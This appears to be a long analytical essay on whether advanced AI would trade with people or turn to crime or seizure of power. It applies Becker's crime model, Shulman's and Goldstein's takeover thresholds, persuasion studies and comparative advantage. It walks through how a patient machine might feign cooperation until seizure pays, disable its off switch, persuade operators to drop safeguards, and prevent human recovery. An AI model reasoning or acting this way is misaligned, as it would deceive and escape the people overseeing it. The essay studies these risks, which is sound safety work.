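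Forste had a reason to expect human help to stay valuable. In a message earlier the same evening, he recommended the later works of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals. For example, a mechanic may know that a particular pump is about to fail. Prices put such knowledge to use without anyone having to collect it. Forste wrote that a superintelligence by itself "can only compute". To do anything else, it would need a vast network of sensors and moving parts, which five billion people already provided. Needing people's knowledge also counts against coercion, since frightened people have reasons to hide what they know.

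He allowed that a superintelligence might see a flaw in Hayek's argument that he could not, and suggested that anyone worried about this should look for the flaw before building such a machine. One likely flaw is that much of this scattered knowledge is about what people want and how to supply it, which a machine that had stopped serving people would not need to know.

The fifth step is also weaker than the fourth. A machine that leaves people alone because they are useful is showing *instrumental benevolence*, or treating others well because doing so serves one's own goals. Its wish to destroy them could remain at full strength until they stop being useful. A human urge may fade if it is never satisfied, but Omohundro's argument suggests that a machine would protect its goals from fading.

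Clemmensen's counterexample of a machine that turns everything into computing capacity is a problem for Forste, who hoped that having many projects would make a machine safe. If all the projects run better on more computers, each one gives the machine another reason to cover the farmland with computers. Damping weakens aims that interfere with other aims, but this harmful step would help every project.

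### What Hall conceded

Hall listed some of the difficulties under the heading "The Bad News". He wrote that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, and that these differences would depend more on which ones got an early lead in acquiring resources. This could remove the evolutionary pressure towards *reciprocal altruism*, which means helping those who are likely to help in return. Tit for tat deters cheating only if the other player can retaliate effectively.

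Hall also conceded that any goal implies self-interest. If two agents with different goals can both use a resource, each will achieve more of its own goal by controlling the resource. This applies even to two machines that both seek the good of humanity, if they have different ideas of what that is. Hall expected corporate AIs to be "aggressive, opportunistic, and selfish", and military ones to be just as disturbing in other ways. He did see an advantage in self-interest, because a community can reward and punish a machine that has something to lose.

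Hall thought no single machine would get far enough ahead to escape this. He expected the first general, self-improving AIs to arrive about a decade before ones significantly more capable than people, partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers" rather than programmers. The models that broke into the Zero Energy network built their own tools, so he seems to have been wrong about which skills would come first, though this doesn't show how large one machine's lead could become.

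In a review of Hall's *Beyond AI* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) complained that Hall had noticed the problem of unequal machines and then dismissed it thoughtlessly. Peter agreed that a very sudden takeoff was improbable, but argued that if some AIs improved faster than others for long enough, most of Hall's discussion of ethics would become irrelevant. He thought it unclear whether Neanderthals would have survived if they had learned to trade with humans. He also objected that the low intelligence of most criminals is reassuring only if their number is what matters, because one fairly intelligent person, such as Mao, can do enormous harm.

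### Machines with no drive to dominate

Later optimists have often relied mainly on the point about motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected common objections to worrying about AI, including the view that a superintelligence would be benevolent and the more modest view that drives for self-preservation and control appear only if someone programs them in.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended something close to the modest view in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They added that machines did not evolve by natural selection, so they had no need for a survival instinct.

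This doesn't depend on Hall's assumptions about trade and punishment, but it doesn't refute the by-product argument, which requires no such instinct. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made that point in a public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a nearby human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

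Zador replied that killing people looks like the best plan only because the example leaves out the risk that others will retaliate. He added that an omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. I think this is a good objection to the claim that the robot would kill, but Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to prevent. A machine with better tools than force might escape human control without hurting anyone.

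LeCun mainly answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. Russell pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had once maximised clicks on a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped doing this, and Russell took that as proof that the objective had been wrong.

### Harm that breaks no law

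A machine with good reasons to obey the law could still do serious harm. Hall mentioned that slavery was a stable way to organise society for many centuries, and it was legal for much of that time.

In the 2019 exchange, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio compared a powerful AI that exploits gaps in its instructions to powerful corporations, which he said often act "legally but immorally". LeCun found the comparison encouraging because societies have long used laws to correct the behaviour of corporations and governments, though he admitted that this occasionally fails. Russell added that some harms are much harder to correct than others. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but it is hard to put a price on manipulating what people believe and want.

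A machine could also get the law changed. Suppose a company would save $10 million a year by dumping waste in a river, but could expect $15 million a year in fines, so it obeys the law. Now suppose a $4 million lobbying campaign has a 50% chance of making the dumping legal for ten years. The campaign's expected gain is $50 million (half of the $100 million saved over ten years) minus the $4 million cost, or $46 million. Even a company that never broke the law would have a strong reason to pay for the campaign. So would a law-abiding machine with the same aims, and the law would restrain it less as it got better at lobbying.

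The claim that honesty is profitable offers little help here, because the profit comes from partners whose business the machine wants to keep, and the people downstream may have nothing to offer. Hall came close to this problem at the end of his chapter. He wrote that if people turned out to be more selfish and less honest than every other kind of mind, AIs might refuse to deal with them, and that people would deserve this. He hoped that people would improve enough to avoid this. Refusing to deal with someone is usually neither a crime nor coercion, but if machines controlled most of the economy, it could leave people with no way to make a living.

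### Persuasion in place of force

Persuasion is probably the most important alternative to force. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this definition, people can still refuse a machine that only persuades.

Current models are very good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift compared with a control group, which had a non-political chat.

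| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

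The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more factual claims per conversation changed minds more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing persuaders' false claims.

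In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

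Truth does not seem to have much of an advantage either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower participants' belief in the theories. Instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Both remedies depend on someone wanting people to know the truth.

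These participants had all agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

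Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is well within the margin of error. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue for basic income. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of its users never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers estimated that users who did see the arguments moved about twice as much as the whole group, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users also rated the chatbot as a little more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

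So far, effective AI persuasion has been fairly easy to notice, but noticing it offers only limited protection. People in the open conversation were far more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they still changed their minds.

It is also unclear how far the weak covert result applies to a superintelligence. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. The machine that Bostrom imagined in 1996 would steer society using patterns that look like coincidence to humans, and he wrote that its power would depend on how much psychology and sociology was left for it to discover. Nobody knows how much that is. For today's systems, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over into the real world.

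People ruled by persuasion would clearly be safer in some ways than people ruled by threats. They could refuse without punishment, rivals could argue back, and the machine would have to keep convincing them as the effect wore off. But people who obey a threat know that someone is forcing them, which gives them a reason to resist or call the police that persuaded people lack, even if the claims that convinced them were false. Persuasion may also be legal, in which case deterrence would do little to prevent it.

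A machine would also need to persuade only the few people who control its safeguards, and they would need to agree only once. Voters who regret a decision can vote differently next time, but operators who let a machine disable its off switch may regret it later and be unable to reverse it.

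## When crime pays: how intelligence changes the calculation

If greater intelligence raises both a machine's honest earnings and its possible gains from crime, what the machine would do depends on the amounts.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to compare the costs and benefits of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more *utility* from it than from using the same time and resources in some other way. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to whoever is choosing, in money or other satisfactions. Becker thought that people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, so he needed no theory of special criminal motives. That makes the model fairly easy to apply to a machine, whose motives might be nothing like a person's.

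### The basic calculation

A simple version of the model has four quantities:

- *w*, what the agent would earn lawfully in the same time
- *G*, what it gains if the crime succeeds
- *p*, the chance of capture
- *F*, the penalty on capture

Crime pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* > *w*

The left side is the average yield of the crime, and the incentive to crime is this yield minus *w*.

This version assumes that a caught offender loses the takings and also suffers the penalty, as a bank robber usually does. In Becker's formula the offender keeps the takings, so the average yield is *G* − *pF*. That fits a company that pays a fine for dumping waste but keeps the money it saved. The two versions give the same result if the punishment in Becker's formula includes the lost takings.

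Suppose a machine can earn 10 from a day of lawful work or spend the day on a fraud worth 30. If it commits the fraud, it has a 50% chance of being caught, losing the 30 and paying a penalty of 40. On average the fraud yields 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 40, or −5, so the machine is better off working. (If it kept the takings even when caught, the fraud would yield 30 − 0.5 × 40, or 10, the same as the work.) The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more intelligent. All the numbers are made up.

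| Change | *w* | *G* | *p* | *F* | Crime yields | Incentive to crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 0.5 | 40 | −5 | −15 |
| Lawful earnings triple | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 40 | −5 | −35 |
| Capture also becomes rare | 30 | 30 | 0.05 | 40 | 26.5 | −3.5 |
| Lawful earnings triple and takings rise | 30 | 200 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| All three change | 30 | 200 | 0.05 | 40 | 188 | 158 |

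The second row is Hall's case. Becker also noted that people have less incentive to commit crimes when they can earn more legally. If intelligence only raised legal earnings, a more intelligent machine would be safer. The last row is the pessimists' case, in which crime yields 188 and honest work only 30. Which row is closest to the truth depends on whether the yield of crime grows faster than legal earnings, and nothing about intelligence in general determines that.

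The third row shows that stealth alone may not make crime pay. A crime cannot yield more than its takings, so if a day's honest work earns at least as much as the best available crime, crime does not pay even when capture is impossible. Hall's argument is therefore safest if the largest crimes open to a machine would yield little compared with what it can earn honestly.

Crime can become the better option even if takings and lawful earnings grow at the same rate. If both amounts in the first row are multiplied by *k*, crime yields 15*k* − 20 and honest work earns 10*k*, so crime pays more than honest work once *k* is greater than 4. The fixed penalty of 40 deterred the weaker machine, but it is too small relative to the stronger machine's takings to deter it.

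However, the penalty might grow too. Becker pointed out that a prison sentence usually costs more to people who could earn more outside. Similarly, a machine that is switched off loses all the work it would otherwise have done. If the penalty also grew by a factor of *k*, crime would yield −5*k*, a loss however large *k* is.

This can deter a machine even when capture is unlikely. In the last row of the table, the machine has only a 5% chance of capture, so the penalty would have to exceed 3,200, or about 107 days of honest earnings at 30 a day, to make crime unprofitable. A machine that expected to run for years would have more than that to lose, provided it cared about distant earnings and someone could still switch it off.

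For a machine, *p* and *F* depend on police, courts and rival machines. The familiar values come from a world in which the offenders are human.

### What the model leaves open

Becker included a person's willingness to break the law among the things that affect how many offences they commit, so he did not assume that everyone is amoral. A machine might dislike crime for its own sake, because of its training or for some other reason, and this dislike would count as an extra cost. The more profitable crime is, the stronger the dislike has to be to keep the machine honest. The machine needs none in the first row of the table, but in the last row the dislike has to be worth more than 158.

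Becker's model also suggests caution about Hall's evidence that career criminals tend to be poor. Becker cited two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which found fewer offences where conviction was more likely or punishment was harsher. The chance of conviction usually mattered more. In the model, this pattern means offenders on balance like risk. People who like risk will accept lower average pay for risky activities, so the typical offender at the margin would earn more in safer, legal work.

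If Becker was right, human criminals may be poor partly because crime attracts people willing to accept bad odds. A machine that cared only about average results would avoid crimes with bad odds but commit any that left it better off on average. The poverty of burglars is weak evidence about whether such crimes exist.

Becker said his model of crime did not require "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation", which he considered a caricature of economics. A superintelligence would come much closer to that caricature than people do, so the model might describe its behavior better than that of human criminals, as long as the machine has fairly stable goals and acts on them.

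### Lawful earnings and the ability to do harm

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how lawful earning power is changing. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do real freelance projects. They collected 240 projects in areas such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, mostly by paying freelancers for work they had already done. Each project came with the client's instructions, any necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

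Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional. The best results have risen quickly:

| Date | Best automation rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Eight months later | 16% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The middle figure comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The last figure is for Claude Fable 5.2 and comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

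The average project cost about $633. If the completed projects were typical in price, the best agent would have earned about $16 per project attempted in October 2025 and $261 in November 2026. The easier projects may well have been cheaper, so the true amounts are probably lower, but the increase is clear.

This is still some way from doing a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that required interaction with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026) argued in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks on this and similar tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could replace digital professionals entirely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard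 for an employee.

Being able to do more work also doesn't guarantee higher earnings. Suppose a company's AI can do a $200 project for $10 in computing costs. At first the company might charge nearly $200 and keep most of the difference. Once many companies rent out equally good models, competition should push the price down towards $10. Customers benefit, but the AI company's *w* might end up very small. Copying makes this worse, because a machine can end up competing with its own copies.

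A machine with abilities that no rival could match could charge much more for its work than one with competitors. But it might also be the hardest to catch and punish, so the same abilities that make honest work most profitable are likely to make crime safer as well.

Competition also lowers the profit from crime. Becker noted that if theft is a competitive industry, what thieves take roughly equals what they put in, including their time and compensation for the risk. If thousands of people use the same model to commit the same fraud, the victims run out or learn to protect themselves, and the takings fall. A machine that found a new kind of crime would not have this problem until others copied the crime.

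When an AI agent completes a freelance project, the money usually goes to whoever runs the agent. The Remote Labor Index is therefore better evidence of what owners can earn honestly than of what machines can. For a machine acting on its own behalf, *w* is whatever it gains from working lawfully, which might be very little if people keep all the proceeds.

The ability to do harm is also rising, as the cyber range results show, and it is largely the same ability. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It makes Fable available to everyone because Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has different safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for vetted users. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mythos led the published comparisons on cybersecurity.

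The company also cut the price of both models by 20%. Cheaper models lower the cost of honest work, and also of crime for anyone who gets past the safeguards.

The evidence shows that both sides of the calculation are growing, but not which is growing faster, because nobody has measured the two trends in the same units. The automation rate rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, and AI models went from never completing the Zero Energy range to completing it every time. Converting these figures into the *w* and *G* of Becker's model would require knowing what a successful break-in is worth, how often an AI gets caught and how much competition there is.

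### Patience

A long-lived machine has more to lose from getting caught, which Hall counted as a reason for it to stay honest. Whether patience favours honesty depends on what happens after the crime.

Economists usually represent patience with a *discount factor*, δ. This is how much a gain in the next round is worth compared with the same gain now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 today, and a payment of 3 in the round after that is worth 2.43. The total value of receiving 3 in every round for ever is

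3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

The total is 30 with a discount factor of 0.9 but only 6 with a factor of 0.5, because an impatient agent gives little weight to later rounds.

Suppose a machine gains 3 in each round from an exchange with people. It could instead seize what they have. It would immediately lose 10, once, in overcoming their resistance, and would gain 5 a round forever, starting in that same round. The total value of the seizure is 5/(1 − δ) − 10.

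Ordinary cheating, by comparison, gains the machine 5 in the first round, but the partner retaliates by never cooperating again, which leaves the machine with 1 in each later round. The discounted total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). These payoffs are illustrative.

| Discount factor | Cooperate | Cheat, then face retaliation | Seize permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | −3.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
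| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 40 |

Patience makes cheating less attractive because a patient machine values the future exchanges it would lose. A very impatient machine cheats because it gets 5 now and gives little weight to the retaliation.

Patience favours honesty only while the victim can still retaliate. If a seizure is permanent, patience makes it more attractive. An impatient machine won't accept a loss of 10 now for gains that mostly come later. At a discount factor of 0.8 the seizure breaks even with cooperation, and a machine more patient than that does better by choosing the seizure.

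But a small chance of retaliation can make a large difference. Suppose that in each round after the seizure there is a 10% chance that people take back control, leaving the machine with nothing from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of seizing falls from 40 to about 16, compared with 30 for cooperation. Even a 3% chance per round would make cooperation the better choice.

The more patient the machine is, the smaller the chance of recovery people need. At a discount factor of 0.99, they would need only about a 0.6% chance per round. But this also means that a patient machine, if it seizes control, has a strong reason to make sure nobody can recover.

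The machine also has to consider how long cooperation would last, because people might replace it with a newer model or switch it off. If there is a 10% chance per round that the exchange ends and the machine gets nothing afterwards, cooperation at a discount factor of 0.9 is worth about 16 instead of 30, while a secure seizure is still worth 40. A machine that expects people to dispose of it soon therefore has less reason to keep cooperating.

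A patient machine might also cooperate because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose the cost of seizing control will fall from 10 to 4 by the next round. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing control now is worth 50 − 10, or 40, while cooperating for one more round and then seizing control is worth 3 + 0.9 × (50 − 4), or 44.4. The machine therefore cooperates for now, and its behaviour so far would look the same as that of a machine that intended to cooperate for ever.

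In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein described a related problem as two rounds of bargaining. If war breaks out in the first round, the winner keeps the benefits in the second. If there is peace, AI may have become stronger by the second round and demand a larger share. People who foresee this have a reason to attack early, and the AI may foresee that and attack first. An AI's willingness to wait while it grows stronger is therefore little reassurance unless people are also willing to wait.

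### How likely success has to be

A machine considering a permanent seizure of power usually cannot be certain that it will succeed. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that such an AI's choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperation, compared with what it would get from successful aggression and from failure.

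Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to protect itself. If people hold resources that the machine could use, it has a reason to attack them. But if the attack might fail, self-protection is a reason not to, since people would probably destroy or restrict a machine that had tried to overthrow them.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *q*. Let *V* be the value of victory to the machine, *D* the value of defeat and *C* the value of continued cooperation. The attack is worth *qV* + (1 − *q*)*D* on average. It is better than cooperation when

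*q* > (*C* − *D*) / (*V* − *D*)

The threshold is high if cooperation is nearly as good as victory, and low if cooperation is nearly as bad as defeat.

Suppose each of two machines would control a tenth of the world's resources if it cooperated, all of the resources if it won a war, and none if it lost. The first machine has open-ended wants, and ten times the resources are worth ten times as much to it. If victory is worth 100, cooperation is worth 10. The second machine is easily satisfied. A tenth of the resources gives it nearly everything it can use, so cooperation is worth 99 to it, compared with 100 for victory. These values are illustrative, as are those in the last two rows of the table.

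| Machine | Cooperation | Defeat | Victory | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended wants | 10 | 0 | 100 | More than 10% |
| Easily satisfied | 99 | 0 | 100 | More than 99% |
| Open-ended wants, offered a larger share | 40 | 0 | 100 | More than 40% |
| Open-ended wants, with nothing to lose | 0 | 0 | 100 | More than 0% |

A machine with open-ended wants would attack people when a machine without such wants, but with the same resources and chance of winning, would leave them alone. The first machine would fight even with a 15% chance of success, for example. People would probably win such a war, but they might suffer terribly.

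Neither machine attacks if its chance of success is 5%. Shulman thought weaker AIs were less threatening than the analysis of very powerful ones suggests, mainly because they are less likely to win a conflict and also have less reason to start one.

Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the risk if people cannot make AIs robustly safe. One is to build machines whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. The other is to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a machine gets from cooperation and what it would get from victory. In the third row of the table, such a commitment promises the machine with open-ended wants four times as large a share, which raises the threshold from 10% to 40%.

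The promise has to be believable. If the machine thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that people will keep it, and otherwise expects the original 10, cooperation is worth 17.5 and the threshold falls to 17.5%. The last row shows the worst case, in which the machine expects to lose everything whatever it does, so it would attack at any chance of success.

Goldstein used a similar comparison to explain why most conflicts do not end in war. Suppose two sides have an equal chance of winning and fighting would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 of the total, to each side. Many possible deals would give each side more than 0.4, and both sides would do better with any of them than by fighting.

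Goldstein was nevertheless pessimistic about AI and humanity reaching a deal. If each side thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 0.64 from war, and no deal could give both that much. He thought such disagreement was especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there would be no earlier wars between AI and humanity to learn from. Some deals would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch in return for a larger share of resources would become easier to defeat, and people could then take the resources back.

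Making machines easily satisfied avoids some of these problems, because even a small and slightly unreliable offer can be nearly as good to them as victory. It also helps with Bostrom's machine that keeps using resources to check its 32 paperclips. If the machine had to fight people for those resources, it would risk the paperclips for a tiny gain in certainty, so it would leave people alone unless it was almost sure to win.

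But a machine may have more than one want, and a single open-ended want can remove much of the protection. Suppose the easily satisfied machine also has a mild desire for unlimited resources, worth 5 to it under cooperation and 50 after victory. Cooperation is now worth 104 and victory 150, so the threshold falls from 99% to about 69%. Developers would need to get every one of the machine's wants right, and current training methods do not let them do that with any confidence.

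These calculations are most useful for machines roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein set aside much stronger machines because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as its advantage grows. An overwhelmingly powerful machine would have little reason to bargain with people. A superintelligence might have a 99.9% chance of success, which is above the threshold even for the easily satisfied machine.

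That machine might still leave people alone if conquest involved small losses. If fighting used up 2 of the 100 that victory would be worth, the machine would get 98 from winning and 99 from cooperating, so it would not attack even if it were certain to win. For the machine with open-ended wants, the same loss raises the threshold only from 10% to 10.2%.

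## Whether a far more productive machine would rather trade or seize

Even a machine certain to win a conflict might avoid one if winning meant losing something, such as the goods people would otherwise have sold to it. Hall believed that people would always have something worth selling, even to machines that were better than them at everything. He based this on *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party does.

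### Hall's example

In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets an hour or four of the more complicated doohickeys. Your neighbour Joe can make one of either. You are better than Joe at both, but you give up two widgets for each doohickey you make, while Joe gives up only one. Joe therefore has the comparative advantage in doohickeys.

You both work for eight hours and specialise. Then you give Joe 12 widgets for his eight doohickeys.

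| | You | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 64 widgets | 8 doohickeys |
| Holdings after the swap | 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys | 12 widgets |
| Time to make the same things alone | 6.5 + 2 = 8.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Time saved | Half an hour | 4 hours |

You can also count the gain in widgets. Making eight doohickeys yourself would have meant making 16 fewer widgets, but you gave Joe only 12. Joe could have made eight widgets in his day, and he got 12. So each of you gains four widgets. Any exchange rate between one and two widgets per doohickey would have left you both better off.

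Now suppose you become a thousand times more productive at making both goods. You still give up two widgets for each doohickey you make, and Joe still gives up one, so the same trade helps you both and still gains you four widgets. But you now make 8,000 widgets an hour, so you could make those four yourself in 1.8 seconds. Even if you bargained Joe down to the fewest widgets he would accept, you would save just 3.6 seconds. If checking his doohickeys for defects takes longer than that, you won't bother to trade.

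The gain from trade could also disappear. Suppose you improved more at doohickeys than at widgets and could make 8,000 of either in an hour. Making a doohickey would then mean giving up one widget, just as it does for Joe, so no trade would benefit you both.

Joe owns the land and energy he needs to live, and these could be worth more to you than what he makes. You make 64,000 widgets a day, and trading with him gains you four, or one part in 16,000. If his land and energy would raise your output by more than that, you would gain more by taking them than by trading, leaving aside whatever you would lose by taking them. At your original productivity, they would have had to raise your output by more than one part in 16.

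This can reverse, depending on how many widgets it takes to seize and guard the land. Suppose Joe's land would add ten widgets a day and guarding it would use up one. Seizing it would gain you nine a day, five more than trade. If the seizure used up 10,000 widgets, the extra five a day would make up for them in 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If guarding the land used up seven a day, trade would always be better. Any risk of punishment or defeat, as in Becker's and Shulman's conditions, also counts against seizing.

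Trading with a thousand Joes would save you half an hour a day again, so humanity as a whole could be a valuable trading partner. But a thousand Joes also have a thousand plots of land, and for each plot, the comparison between trading and seizing is the same as before.

The theorem proves that two parties can gain from trade whenever they give up different amounts of one good to make another. It compares trading with working alone and assumes that both parties keep what they have, so it does not prove that trade beats seizure. It also does not prove that Joe can live on his earnings. At these rates he can get at most 16 widgets for a day's work. If machines bid up the price of land until a day's food costs 20 widgets, he starves, even though he gains from every trade.

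### What happened to the horses

This has arguably already happened to horses. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, according to the historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008). Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

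A longer version of the passage, in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, explains that railways had already taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery. Horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons short distances. They worked alongside better machines for most of a century, until the internal combustion engine took over those jobs too. Even if people worked profitably alongside AI for a long time, that would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement would last.

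The economic argument that people could follow the horses comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He considered machines that can replace people in every kind of work. In a standard model, the economy's output is

*A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*.

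Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If machines increase the supply of labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6% of their earlier level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall only to about 50%, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. Doubling *A* would then return wages to about their earlier level.

Barnett thought technology might well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

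Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argued that people are in a better position than horses were. Engines were roughly a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did, which left horses with nothing to specialise in, as in the example of the machine that makes 8,000 of either good. AI's abilities are much more uneven, so people should keep a comparative advantage in something. People can also use new technology, which horses could not. Finally, people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

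The point about unevenness may not hold for long. Tabarrok himself said he would worry if progress in robotics closed the gap while AI's intelligence stagnated. His worst case was fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence, which would replace many workers without adding much to technological progress or incomes.

Ownership matters more than wages. Barnett said that people could live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if their wages would not feed them. Horses had no such income because they owned nothing. But dividends depend on people keeping their property, and a machine acting for itself might take it. Joe could live off the rent from his land if his wages were low, but high wages would not stop a machine from taking the land.

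For this reason, horses are a better test of whether a useless worker can earn a living than of whether a stronger party will take a weaker one's property. The history of colonisation is more relevant to the second question. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) pointed out that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade.

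### The economics of taking

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote that people can make a living in two ways: by producing things to exchange or by taking what others produce. Most of economics assumes that people keep what they own unless they agree to sell it, which Hirshleifer thought ignored half the subject. Economists can study both producing and taking with the same tools, because both respond to incentives.

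Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, reviewed the models that came out of this idea. In the basic one, no court or police force protects anyone's property. Each side divides its resources between making goods and making weapons, and the winner takes all the goods. If the two sides have *G*₁ and *G*₂ weapons, the first side's chance of winning is

*G*₁^*m* / (*G*₁^*m* + *G*₂^*m*)

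where *m* is the decisiveness of conflict, or how much a lead in weapons improves the chance of winning.

Surprisingly, the model can favor the less productive side. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources and *m* is 1. The first side can turn a unit of resources into four goods and the second into only one, but they are equally good at making weapons. If their property were secure, the first would have 400 goods and the second 100. Without secure property, the first side puts about 42 units into weapons and the second about 83. Together they make only 250 goods, and the second side has a two-in-three chance of getting them all.

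The less productive side has a comparative advantage in fighting because it gives up fewer goods to make weapons, so it wins more often. Hirshleifer (1991) described a similar pattern in *The Paradox of Power*, in which poorer contenders fight harder and often gain on richer ones.

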